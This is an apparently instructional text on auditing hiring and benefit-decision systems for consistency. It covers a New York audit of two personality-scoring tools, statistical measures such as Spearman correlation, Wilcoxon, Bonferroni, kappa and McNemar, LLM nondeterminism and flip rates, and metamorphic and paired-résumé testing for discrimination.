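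A small pilot can catch this kind of problem early. The auditor scores a few invented résumés, then altered copies with the same contact details, then the originals again. If the originals' scores change more than they do when rescored without the altered copies in between, the system may not be scoring each résumé independently.

### The vendor's offer to help

Humantic AI noticed the audit a week after it began and offered to collaborate. Rhea and colleagues declined, to limit conflicts of interest and keep their freedom to criticise. They knowingly gave up possible access to the vendor's data, model and design decisions.

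Declining the vendor's offer was defensible, but the vendor could probably have explained the email links and dated any changes to the model. Declining also could not make the audit secret again. The auditors had no reason to think that the vendor altered its product in response to the audit, but they could not rule it out. They could instead have finished the outside tests, recorded the results in writing and only then asked the vendor for its records.

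### Compare the order and the level of the scores

Suppose the résumé scorer from the earlier sections rates five applicants from PDFs, then rates them again from the same text pasted into a box. The last two columns of this invented table show two possible sets of pasted-text scores.

| Applicant | PDF | Pasted text, if everyone shifts | Pasted text, if the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 48 | 40 | 61 |
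| Ben | 55 | 47 | 72 |
| Chloe | 61 | 53 | 48 |
| Dev | 67 | 59 | 67 |
| Ella | 72 | 64 | 55 |

Rank-order stability means that applicants keep their places relative to one another. The auditors measured it with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. Without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

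where n is the number of applicants and d is the difference between an applicant's two ranks.

If every applicant scores eight points lower on the pasted text than on the PDF, their ranks stay the same. Every rank difference d is zero, so ρ = 1. But an employer who interviews people scoring above 65 would interview Dev and Ella based on their PDFs and nobody based on the pasted text.

If the order changes, the same five scores go to different people. The average stays at 60.6, but the squared rank differences add up to 26, so ρ = 1 − 156/120 = −0.3. Ben gains an interview and Ella loses hers.

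The auditors took their thresholds from a psychometrics textbook by Nunnally and Bernstein. A correlation of 0.80 is enough for comparing groups, where individual errors tend to average out. For decisions about individuals, 0.90 is the "bare minimum" and 0.95 the "desirable standard". If a score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the typical error in one person's score under the standard model of measurement error is 10 × √(1 − r), where r is the reliability. This is about 4.5 points at 0.80, 3.2 at 0.90 and 2.2 at 0.95.

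A test of whether the correlation differs significantly from zero would be far too easy to pass. With 89 people, a correlation of about 0.21 would be enough, but a tool that ranked people so differently on two occasions would be useless for choosing between them.

Locational stability means that one version of the input does not generally produce higher scores than the other. The auditors tested it with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. For each person, they subtracted one score from the other. The test ranks these differences by size, ignoring their signs, and compares the total rank of the increases with that of the decreases. If there is no general shift, the two totals should be similar. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce an imbalance at least as large as the one observed.

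Sample size matters a great deal. In the invented table's case where everyone shifts, all five applicants lose eight points. The probability of five differences all going the same way by chance is 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625, so even this result would miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

The third measure, total change, is the sum of how far each of a person's scores moved, in either direction, divided by the largest possible sum. Suppose Crystal's four scores for one applicant went from 5, 10, 25 and 60 to 5, 10, 60 and 25. Two scores moved by 35 points each, for a total of 70. Because the four scores always add up to 100, the most they could move is 200, so the total change is 70/200 = 0.35.

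Auditors now apply similar measures to language models. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), an audit of AI models that rate résumés, reports both rank-order and locational stability.

### Correct for the number of tests

The auditors compared nine traits across eleven pairs of inputs for Humantic AI, which required 99 Wilcoxon tests. At a threshold of 0.05, they could expect about five false alarms even if the tool had no general shifts, so they used two corrections.

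The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests:

α_Bonferroni = α / m,

where α is the original threshold and m is the number of tests. For Humantic AI this gives 0.05/99, or about 0.0005. Crystal had four traits and five pairs of inputs, so its threshold was 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of even one false alarm to 5% or less, but it can easily miss real shifts.

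The Benjamini-Hochberg correction is less strict. It aims to limit the expected share of false alarms among the results that the auditor calls significant. The auditor sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold:

α_Benjamini-Hochberg = (k / m) × α,

where k is the p-value's place in the list. The auditor finds the largest p-value that is within its threshold, then counts that one and all the smaller ones as significant. Suppose five tests give 0.004, 0.018, 0.027, 0.035 and 0.60. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four results are significant. Bonferroni would accept only the first.

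A strict correction for multiple tests makes it harder to find a significant effect. In most research this works against the person claiming the effect, but in a stability audit it helps the vendor, because the tool passes unless the auditor finds a significant shift. A small sample helps the vendor for the same reason. To show that a tool is stable, an auditor should therefore decide in advance how large a shift is tolerable, then check that the data rule out anything larger.

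### What the comparisons found

The table gives the lowest and highest rank correlations across the traits. For résumés, the Humantic AI figures come from the versions without names and contact details.

| What varied | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (same résumé, scored twice in a row) | 1.000 | 0.9999 to 1.000 |
| Scoring date, 31 days apart | 1.000 | 0.962 to 0.998 |
| File format | 0.822 to 0.918 | 0.982 to 0.998 |
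| LinkedIn link added to résumé | not tested | 0.077 to 0.688 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.233 to 0.526 | 0.090 to 0.394 |
| LinkedIn profile, 7 to 10 months apart | 0.531 to 0.868 | 0.225 to 0.768 |
| Twitter account, 7 to 9 months apart | not applicable | 1.000 |

The top row is the baseline, where each tool scored the same résumés twice. Crystal gave identical scores both times, and Humantic AI changed only a few people's scores, by tiny amounts. Random variation therefore cannot explain the low figures in the lower rows, though it is a much bigger problem with language models.

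Crystal's correlations between file formats fell below the bare minimum for Dominance (0.822) and Influence (0.826). The correlation for Steadiness was higher, at 0.918, but some scores still changed a lot. Nobody scored between 40 and 50 on that trait, while many people scored in the 20s or around 60. Two people scored about 30 from plain text and 60 from a PDF, and two others did the reverse. A correlation can stay high if most people's scores hardly change, so auditors should also plot each person's pair of scores.

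The timing of the scoring weakens the format result. The auditors finished scoring the PDFs by mid-January 2021 but did not start scoring the plain text until 31 March. They argue that the delay did not matter because Crystal's scores were perfectly repeatable, but they tested repeatability only during April. An update to Crystal in February or March could have caused some of the difference. Scoring both formats on the same day would have ruled this out.

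Adding a LinkedIn link to a résumé had a much larger effect on Humantic AI's scores. For Extraversion, the correlation between the two versions was 0.077, and the median score rose from 4.14 to 6.38. The median for Dominance fell from 6.90 to 5.65. Rhea and colleagues caution that the two runs were about four months apart, but their list of dates puts them about two weeks apart, in late March and early April. The shorter gap makes the finding stronger. Humantic AI also rescored the résumés without links in late April, and those scores correlated with the March ones at 0.962 or higher. A change in the model could explain the result only if the vendor made it and reversed it within a month.

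The comparison between résumés and LinkedIn profiles in Crystal best isolates the effect of the input type, because the auditors scored both on the same day. The correlations ranged from 0.233 for Dominance to 0.526 for Influence, all far below 0.90.

For Humantic AI, every version of this comparison had a flaw. Scores from résumés without contact details correlated with LinkedIn scores at as little as 0.090, but the auditors scored those résumés four months after the profiles. The original résumés, scored at the same time as the profiles, had higher correlations, from 0.177 to 0.712. However, 57 of those 84 résumés contained some form of LinkedIn link, so the tool had probably read LinkedIn for both scores. The other 27 gave correlations between −0.310 and 0.297, but that is a very small group. All three comparisons fall far short of 0.90 despite having different flaws, which is strong evidence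 that the tool scores résumés and LinkedIn profiles inconsistently.

Crystal's median scores hardly changed in any of the tests, so the auditors reported no locational instability. Their published figures contain one exception, the comparison of résumés with LinkedIn for Influence, which has a p-value of 0.0012, below the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0025. Comparing medians may have hidden this difference, since the Wilcoxon test uses each person's change in score and can detect a shift that leaves the median unchanged.

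Humantic AI's 31-day test has the opposite problem. The tool failed because of one trait, Openness, whose median dropped from 6.15 to 6.13. The p-value, 0.0071, was the 26th smallest of the 99, so its Benjamini-Hochberg threshold was about 0.013 and the shift was statistically significant. But the shift is too small to matter to almost any applicant, and a simple pass or fail gives it the same weight as the collapse in Extraversion.

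Results over longer periods are harder to interpret. LinkedIn scores changed a lot within ten months, but the students could have edited their profiles and the vendors could have updated their models. The vendors set no time limit on comparing scores, so the result still counts against them, though it does not show the cause. Humantic AI's Twitter scores did not change at all in seven to nine months. The tool may be stable, or it may have stored the first result and returned it again.

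### How far the results reach

The sample was small and unusually uniform, consisting of technical students at one university with an average age of 26. With 89 people, the 95% confidence interval for the consistency of Crystal's Dominance score across file formats is roughly 0.74 to 0.88, entirely below the 0.90 minimum. For Steadiness, the interval is about 0.88 to 0.95, so it is unclear whether the tool meets the minimum. An auditor should decide before the test whether the estimate or the whole interval has to meet it.

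Uniformity matters because a correlation depends on how much people differ, as well as on how much the tool errs. In the standard model,

reliability = V / (V + E),

where V is the variance of people's true scores and E is the variance of the errors. If these students were more alike than ordinary applicants, their correlations would be too low. A group with twice the true variance would bring Crystal's 0.82 on file format up to about 0.90. But raising the 0.233 between résumés and LinkedIn to 0.90 would take about 30 times the variance. Rhea and colleagues also point out that employers tend to compare applicants with similar backgrounds, so a uniform group may be fairly realistic.

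The auditors did not test the written personality descriptions or the "job fit" and "match" scores, though these matter to employers. They could not calculate a flip rate because they had no data on hiring decisions. They also had to drop inputs that produced no profile, including 11 of the 32 Twitter accounts.

The auditors concluded that neither tool was a valid instrument for high-stakes decisions. The evidence supports this well for an employer who mixed résumés with LinkedIn profiles. It is weaker for one who used Crystal and accepted only PDF résumés, since that employer would have avoided the format and source problems. The scores might still have been useless, but a consistency test could not show that.

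The audit had no independent measure of the students' personalities, so it could not show which of two conflicting scores was closer to the truth. It could still put a limit on how accurate both could be. If the errors in the two scores are unrelated, the correlation between the scores equals the product of their correlations with the true trait. Crystal's Dominance scores from résumés and LinkedIn profiles had a correlation of 0.233. That would be the result if both scores correlated with the true trait at about 0.48 (√0.233), but also if the résumé score were perfect and the LinkedIn score correlated with the trait at only 0.233.

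Giving the 94 students a personality questionnaire would have helped. Grunenberg, Peters and colleagues explain in *Machine learning in recruiting* that traditional assessments ask candidates to describe themselves in this way. The students' answers would not have been entirely accurate either, since applicants have good reason to describe the person an employer wants. But Crystal now bases its accuracy figure on people's reports about themselves and their peers, so it would have little reason to object to an auditor using self-reports.

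## Running the same input again

Crystal and Humantic AI showed almost no random variation between repeat runs, but an auditor cannot assume the same of a language model. A screener that uses a language model may advance an applicant and then reject the same résumé a minute later, so the auditor first has to measure how much the results vary when the input stays the same.

### Why one input can get two answers

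A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a number, called a logit, for every token that could come next. Software turns these numbers into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is a setting called the temperature. The software then draws a token at random according to the probabilities. Suppose the screener has only two possible answers, "advance" and "reject", and the logit for "advance" is higher by 1. At a temperature of 1 it advances the applicant 73% of the time, at 0.5 88% of the time, and at 0.2 more than 99% of the time. At a temperature of zero, the software skips the draw and takes the token with the highest logit.

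Models often give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, a setting that should make their output repeatable. In 2025 the AI laboratory Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. Nowrin's slides, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, named after the laboratory's article, report that the model produced 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. The answers first differed at the 103rd token.

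The cause is that computers round after each step of a sum, so the order of addition can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes to 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes to 0.1. According to Thinking Machines, quoted in Willison (2025), the order varies mainly because the load on the server varies. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and to save time it adds numbers in a different order for different batch sizes. Many engineers had thought that the order varied because parallel processors finished their work at unpredictable times. The rounding differences are tiny, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the rest of the answer may then change too.

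An applicant's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time. An auditor who runs every test at three in the morning might measure less variation than applicants encounter at noon.

When Thinking Machines rewrote the calculations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. The new version was slower. A post on OpenAI's developer forum about the article reports that one task took 42 seconds instead of 26, about 62% longer. According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), the team behind SGLang, a program for running language models, later reduced the slowdown to about 34%.

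Even so, few services seem to use the method for ordinary traffic. *LLM-42* (2026) points out that a single request for a repeatable answer forces the whole batch through the slower calculations, which in one test cut the server's output by 56%. The slowdown is shrinking, however. *CoRun* (2026) controls the sizes in which the server processes requests, and produces repeatable output 15% to 324% faster than the earlier method. But *Vosti* (2026) explains that repeatable arithmetic isn't enough if other parts of the server, such as its store of partly processed prompts, change the inputs to the model's calculations. The auditor should therefore ask whether the live service runs in a repeatable mode, and test it whatever the answer.

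Many systems also add material to the user's input. A benefits chatbot might search the agency's website before answering, and if the search finds a different page the second time, the model receives a different input for the same question. Tools that consult a calendar or a database can have the same effect. To test whether retrieval causes the flips, the auditor can save the documents from the first run and supply them again in the second, though this usually requires the vendor's help. The main flip rate should still come from the complete system, since that is what people use.

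### How to run the test

The auditor first sets every option explicitly, because defaults change. Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* warns that a request that omits the "effort" setting, which controls how much the model reasons, now runs at medium effort. On Claude Opus 5 it ran at high. Some options have no effect even when set. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, notes that Claude Sonnet 5 ignores any temperature setting. The request still succeeds, so an auditor could report testing at temperature zero when the setting was never applied.

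The test should use the same settings as the live product. If the vendor runs its screener at a temperature of 1, a test at 0 measures a configuration that the vendor doesn't use on applicants.

For each run, the auditor records the input, the settings, the model version, the time and the full output. The version matters because an update halfway through the test would look like random variation. Each run starts in a new session so the model's earlier answers are not in its input. The vendor should also confirm that the system is not returning stored results. Repeating the runs at different times of day shows the effect of server load.

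Auditors need to count changes in a system's decisions separately from changes in its wording. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) had six models carry out 19 office tasks ten times each. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time, even when the model had used the same tools in the same order. An auditor who counted every change in wording as a changed decision would have found almost no consistency.

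Before seeing any outputs, the auditor should write down a rule for reading a decision from the text. "You may qualify, but please send more documents" could count as a yes, a no or neither. If the rule puts it in a third category, "unclear", a change from "yes" to "unclear" is also a flip.

### How many applicants and how many repeats

Suppose the screener advances a particular applicant with probability p on each run, independently of the other runs. Two runs disagree with probability

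2p(1 − p).

If p is 0.9, two runs disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. Five runs all agree with probability p⁵ + (1 − p)⁵, or about 59%, so about two in five such applicants will get conflicting results across five runs.

The flip rate for a group is the average of 2p(1 − p) over its members, and very different groups can have the same average. A rate of about 4% could mean that every applicant has a 98% chance of the usual result, or that 92% always get the same result while the other 8% have an even chance of either result. Two runs per applicant cannot distinguish these cases, but ten can. In the first case, about 18% of applicants would get mixed results over ten runs. In the second, only about 8% would, and their results would be split nearly evenly. The second case is arguably worse, because all the arbitrariness falls on a few people.

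More repeats tell the auditor about individuals, but a reliable figure for the whole group needs more applicants. If the auditor runs 300 independent cases twice each and sees no flips, the 95% upper bound on the flip rate is the value of f that solves

(1 − f)³⁰⁰ = 0.05,

which is just under 1%. (Dividing 3 by the number of cases gives nearly the same answer.) The cases must be 300 different applicants. Running 10 applicants 60 times each also produces 300 separate pairs of runs, but it says little about anyone else.

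A sample of 300 would be just enough to show that the résumé vendor met the 1% limit proposed earlier, but only if nothing flipped. If the true flip rate were 0.5%, half the limit, the vendor would still have a 78% chance of at least one flip and would then fail to prove its claim. A vendor that is confident in its product should therefore want a larger sample. With 2,000 applicants, the auditor could allow up to 12 flips and still put the upper bound below 1%, and the same vendor would pass about 79% of the time.

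The choice of applicants matters as much as their number, because most flips happen near the cut-off. In *When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated*, Gao and Jiang (2026) asked GPT-5.5 to score 191 borderline pairs of invented résumés and real job postings three times each. With a cut-off of 0.75, only 2 of the 191 pairs passed in some runs and failed in others. With a cut-off of 0.59 applied to the same scores, 15 did. The number rose because more applicants had scores close to the cut-off, not because the model was more erratic. An auditor should therefore use the employer's real cut-off and a realistic mix of applicants, then test extra borderline cases and report them separately.

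The share of mixed cases across three runs is higher than the flip rate between any two, because a third run gives another opportunity for a different result. Here, the 15 mixed cases are 8% of the total but correspond to a flip rate of about 5%. A report that gives the share of mixed cases therefore has to state the number of runs.

A case that gives the same result three times can still give a different one on a later run. Across two models, Gao and Jiang took 71 cases that a single-call screener had passed three times out of three and ran each one three more times. Eleven of them failed at least once.

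### Flip rate, kappa and intraclass correlation

The flip rate is the easiest measure to understand and usually the one to report first for a decision. But it can make a very selective system look more consistent than it is. A screener that advanced 2.5% of applicants by lottery would have a flip rate of just under 5%.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the share of cases in which the two runs agree and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance, given how often each run advances people. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The invented table below shows two runs on 1,000 applicants, with the same flip rate each time.

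| Share advanced in each run | Advanced twice | Advanced once | Flip rate | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 480 | 40 | 4% | 0.92 |
| 10% | 80 | 40 | 4% | 0.78 |
| 2.5% | 5 | 40 | 4% | 0.18 |

In the bottom row, 20 of the 25 people who advance in the first run do not advance in the second. This is hard to see from the flip rate but clear from kappa.

Kappa can depend on a handful of cases when one outcome is rare. *BenchBench* (2026) gives an example with Krippendorff's alpha, a close relative of kappa. Two people checked 146 machine-written test questions for fatal flaws and agreed on 97.3% of them, yet alpha was only 0.32. They flagged five questions in total, only one of which was flagged by both. Changing one rater's label on a single question could have raised alpha to 0.56 or lowered it to about −0.01. A low kappa may therefore reflect a serious problem or only a sample that is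 too small, so the auditor should print the counts beside it. Kappa is also a poor way to compare two employers whose selection rates differ, as the table shows.

Auditors usually measure the consistency of numerical scores with the intraclass correlation (ICC). It uses the earlier reliability formula, V / (V + E), where V is the variance between applicants and E is the variance between repeat runs for the same applicant. Suppose repeat scores for the same applicant have a standard deviation of 3 points, so E is 9. If the standard deviation between applicants is 10 points, the ICC is 100/109, or 0.92. In a more uniform group, where that standard deviation is 4 points, the ICC is 16/25, or 0.64, even though the screener's repeat scores vary no more than before.

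Many decisions can also change between runs even when the ICC is high. If scores follow a bell curve and the cut-off is in the middle, the flip rate is arccos(ICC)/π. An ICC of 0.92 is above the 0.90 minimum that the New York auditors used for decisions about individuals, but it gives a flip rate of 13%. When a score leads to a decision, the auditor should report the ICC, the typical variation in points and the flip rate at the real cut-off.

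### Right once and right every time

Developers usually publish a model's average success rate, which can be high even if the model often fails on a second attempt. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured the difference between average and consistent success on questions most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They wrote 544 prompts in families of four close variants and tested 18 models. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be consistently right across repeats and close variants.

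Some of this fall is arithmetic, since a model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right only 89% of the time. The questions were also harder for models than everyday ones, because each family grew from a prompt that at least one model had got wrong. The 86% also combines repeats with changes of wording, which an auditor would want to separate. Still, the result matters to anyone who plans to use a model without supervision. All five models could get at least one answer right in every family, so they didn't lack the basic ability.

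Agents use software tools to carry out a task over many steps, so they have more opportunities to go wrong. If an agent has a 99% chance of repeating each step correctly, it gets through 20 steps only 82% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) ran an agent based on GPT-5 ten times on a set of ordinary computer tasks. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% all ten times.

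Two agents with similar average success rates can also differ in how consistently they succeed. *AeroCopilotBench* (2026) tested 12 models on 73 aircraft emergency tasks in a simulated cockpit, with three runs of each. In nearly a third of the 876 combinations of model and task, the model succeeded in some runs and failed in others. Qwen3.7-max and Gemini 3.5 Flash each succeeded in about 59% of runs, but Qwen completed 51% of the tasks in all three runs, compared with 43% for Gemini. When a model failed because it left out a step, it had often carried out that step in another run of the same task.

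Newer models still give inconsistent results when a task is repeated. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each of 191 tasks in research and customer service. They set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it. For each task they calculated (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. This is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The averages were low for all the models, including the latest, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to approach a task.

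Some variation in an agent's actions is harmless. Yagubyan found that the order in which agents used their tools was 87% similar between runs on average, while the details they entered into those tools were 69% similar. Agents were right 90% of the time in the half of cases where the order varied least, and 61% of the time in the other half. Variation in the details had no clear link to mistakes, since much of it was trivial, such as writing "alice" for "Alice". That finding may not apply to a system that enters payment amounts. The models were also fairly old by the time the study appeared.

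Removing the randomness from a model does not always make its results more consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues set the temperature to zero and used calculations that do not depend on batch size. Two models then solved a net of about 20 more tasks in all three runs, but a third solved 20 fewer. None became fully repeatable, presumably because small differences on the computer's screen or in its timing still affected what the agent did.

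Clearer instructions improved consistency more dependably. When the researchers rewrote the tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share that the GPT-5 agent solved three times out of three rose from 45% to 58%, and Claude's rose from 61% to 67%. Some of the inconsistency had come from requests that the agent could reasonably read in more than one way. An auditor who uses vague tasks may fault an agent for choosing different acceptable readings on different runs.

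### When randomness is a fault

Whether variation is a fault depends on what the system is for. A person who asks a chatbot for gift ideas twice probably wants two different lists. Rabanser and colleagues accept that in creative work it may not matter if an agent takes a different route each time. They also argue that the standard should be higher for agents that act more independently, since a person who reviews each output can catch some failures.

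With a disability benefit decision, though, two people with the same circumstances have a claim to the same answer, and someone who is refused cannot be given a proper reason if the next run would have approved the application. Randomness also favours people with the time and knowledge to keep applying. An applicant with a 10% chance on each run has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten applications.

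One defence is that people are inconsistent too. *Scalable Conversational Assessment* (2026) collects evidence from examinations, including a British medical exam in which differences in examiners' strictness changed about one pass or fail result in 25. This is a fair reason not to demand perfection from a machine that replaces a human examiner. But the figure describes disagreement between examiners, whereas a flip rate describes variation in one system's answers to the same input. A proper comparison would have the same officials decide the same cases again, without seeing their first decisions.

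Vendors can make a system more consistent by running it several times on the same input and taking the majority decision. For an applicant with a 90% chance of advancing, the majority decision of five runs is "advance" 99% of the time. Two such majority decisions disagree less than 2% of the time, compared with 18% for single runs. But the method barely helps with borderline applicants. For one with a 55% chance, the disagreement falls only from 49.5% to 48%.

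Taking the majority vote of five runs also hides which cases are borderline, because a 3–2 vote and a 5–0 vote both produce "advance". Fixing the random numbers so that each applicant always gets the same result hides them too. A borderline applicant's result still depends on chance, but running the system again no longer reveals this. For benefit decisions, the agency should therefore keep the individual votes and send close cases to a person. The auditor should repeat the whole five-run procedure to measure its flip rate, and ask to see the individual votes.

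## Changing details that should not change the result

After using repeat runs to establish a noise baseline, the auditor changes a detail that should not matter, such as a résumé's layout or the surname at the top, and checks whether the decision changes. The New York auditors did this when they gave Crystal the same résumé as a PDF and as plain text. Software engineers call the general method metamorphic testing.

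*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) proposed this kind of test for programs whose answers are hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest route through a network. If the program reports a distance of 34 from A to B, nobody can easily confirm that no shorter route exists. But when every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from B to A must be the same. If the program reports 37 for the return journey, the tester can tell that it contains an error without knowing the true distance.

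A résumé scorer presents the same difficulty, so the auditor states a relation that must hold between two outputs. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such a relation as

Rᵢ(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Rₒ(f(x₁), f(x₂)),

where f is the system, x₁ is the original input and x₂ is the altered one. If the inputs are related in the way Rᵢ describes, the outputs must be related in the way Rₒ describes. For the résumé scorer, Rᵢ might be "x₂ states the same qualifications as x₁ in different words", and Rₒ might be "both get the same decision". The auditor takes a résumé, makes the altered copy, runs both and records a failure if the decisions differ.

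A relation only has to be written once. Terragni (2026) points out in *From Untestable to Testable* that software can then apply it to millions of inputs, even if none of them is labeled with the right answer.

The two outputs do not always have to match. If a model describes Charles II as the son of Charles I, swapping the two names in the question should turn "son" into "father". Cho and colleagues collected 191 relations from earlier research and tried 36 of them on three language models, in about 560,000 tests. The models failed 18% of the tests on average, and 80% of those that swapped the names in a one-way relationship. Those models are old, so the list of relations is more useful to an auditor than the failure rates.

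### Five kinds of change

The table gives an invented example of each usual change. The last column describes a case where the same change could legitimately affect the result.

| Change | Example | When it could matter |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | "Managed six people" becomes "led a team of six" | The job is to write advertising copy |
| Layout | Two columns become one | The job is in graphic design |
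| Order of options | Candidate B comes before candidate A | The employer ranks equal candidates by date of application |
| Language | A question about benefits is in Spanish, not English | The question is part of an English test |
| Name or other sign of identity | Greg Baker becomes Jamal Baker | The system checks names against passports |

A relation that suits one task may not suit another. Cho and colleagues use synonyms as an example. Replacing "tallest building" with "highest building" should not affect the answer to a question, but replacing "great" with "superb" in a film review could reasonably raise the score in a system that measures enthusiasm.

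### Rewritten résumés and reversed decisions

In *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, Chen and Xiao (2026) tested whether wording and layout affect how language models score résumés. They took the requirements for 17 occupations from O\*NET, an American jobs database, and invented six candidates for each: two qualified, two borderline and two underqualified. Each candidate had a résumé in bullet points and four rewritten versions. One added padding, one turned the bullets into paragraphs, one had the smooth style of AI-written prose, and one imitated the jumbled text that software can produce when it extracts words from a document. A program checked that each of the 510 résumés kept the required facts and added no skills, and it rejected 5.

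The models scored one résumé at a time. Chen and Xiao then compared the scores of two candidates for the same job, first with both résumés in the original style and again with both in one of the rewritten styles. They counted a flip if the rewriting changed which candidate scored higher, or if it created or broke a tie. They also recorded how often the candidate they had designed to be stronger got the higher score. The table shows five of the systems they tested.

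| System | Stronger candidate scored higher | Decisions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.1% | 29.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.4% | 41.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 55.1% | 28.5% |
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 48.8% | 4.0% |

The model that most often scored the stronger candidate higher still reversed nearly three in ten decisions after the rewrites. Keyword matching rarely reversed a decision, because the rewrites kept most of the phrases it searches for, but it scored the stronger candidate higher less than half the time.

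Accuracy and consistency did not always improve together. When Chen and Xiao gave Gemma its instructions in the model's own chat format, Gemma scored the stronger candidate higher twice as often (57.6%, up from 28.7%), but its flip rate rose from 36.3% to 45.6%.

It is unclear how much of the flipping came from the rewrites. Chen and Xiao report no noise baseline, so some decisions might have flipped on a second run of the same résumé. About a fifth of the comparisons were between candidates of the same level, where a tiny change in score can reverse the order. On the other hand, both résumés in a pair always changed style together. Real applicants choose their styles independently, and a polished résumé competing with a plain one might produce larger effects. All six models were small ones from 2024, so the figures are a poor guide to what a leading model would do now.

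### Telling arbitrary flips from directional ones

A flip rate shows how many decisions changed but not whether the change helped or harmed people overall. Suppose an auditor runs 1,000 applicants through the résumé scorer, once with their original résumés and once with an altered copy, and gets these results:

| | Altered copy advances | Altered copy rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Original advances | 440 | 60 |
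| Original rejected | 40 | 460 |

Sixty applicants moved from advance to reject and 40 moved the other way, so the flip rate is 100/1,000, or 10%. The scorer advanced 500 of the originals and 480 of the altered copies, a net fall of only 2 percentage points.

McNemar's test shows whether chance could easily explain the imbalance between 60 and 40. It ignores the 900 applicants whose result stayed the same, because they provide no evidence about direction. If the alteration favoured neither direction, each flip would be like the toss of a fair coin. The test statistic is

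χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 40)² / (60 + 40) = 4.0,

where b and c are the numbers of flips in each direction. Chance alone would produce a value of 4.0 or more with a probability of about 0.046, just under the usual 0.05 threshold. This formula is an approximation, however, and an exact calculation for 100 coin tosses gives 0.057, just over the threshold. The auditor should choose the version of the test before seeing the results, and should regard evidence this close to the line as weak.

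Now suppose that 6% of decisions also flip when the auditor runs the unchanged résumés twice. The alteration then accounts for only about 4 of the 10 percentage points. If the auditor measured the 6% on another 1,000 applicants, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is about 1.6 to 6.4 points.

Random flips are equally likely in either direction, so about 30 of those 60 would go each way. Subtracting them leaves roughly 30 applicants whom the alteration moved down and 10 whom it moved up, which is still a net shift of 20 people. Noise therefore inflates the flip rate but does not change the average net shift. It also makes a shift harder to detect, since without noise, 30 downward flips and 10 upward would give a McNemar statistic of 10 and a p-value of about 0.002.

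The next table compares the example with two other possible results for 1,000 applicants.

| Advance to reject | Reject to advance | Flip rate | Net shift | McNemar's test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 10% | 2 points | 4.0 (p ≈ 0.046) |
| 50 | 50 | 10% | 0 | 0 (p = 1) |
| 20 | 0 | 2% | 2 points | 20 (p < 0.001) |

If altering the detail flips 50 decisions from interview to rejection and 50 the other way, the inconsistency is arbitrary, and people with the altered version do no worse as a group. If it flips 20 decisions from interview to rejection and none the other way, the inconsistency is directional, though it affects fewer people.

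Reporting only the flip rate would make the 20–0 result look like the best of the three, while reporting only the net shift would miss the 50–50 result entirely. Comparing group selection rates would also miss it, because the impact ratio (one group's selection rate divided by that of the group selected most often) would be 1.

### From paired applicants to paired résumés

Direction matters most when the altered detail signals someone's race, sex or religion. Tests for discrimination on these grounds are much older than algorithm auditing. Oh and Yinger trace paired testing in housing to the 1950s, when scholars and community groups worked together to compare how equally qualified home-seekers from different groups fared. Gaddis (2017), in *An Introduction to Audit Studies in the Social Sciences*, explains that such experiments are useful where people would give socially acceptable answers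 to a survey. For example, landlords who turn away Black tenants are unlikely to admit it when surveyed.

*Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) describes how the method changed. In the 1970s, the American housing department sponsored large studies that found discrimination against Black tenants and buyers across the country. Many researchers later switched to written applications because two human testers always differ in ways other than race, however carefully they are matched. In the best-known study, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan answered over 1,300 newspaper job advertisements with four résumés each and varied the names. Résumés with White-sounding names received about 50% more callbacks.

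An auditor can send a language model the same text under different names by starting a new session for each one. Researchers studying employers can't send one employer the same résumé under two names without arousing suspicion, so they vary the résumés too and compare averages.

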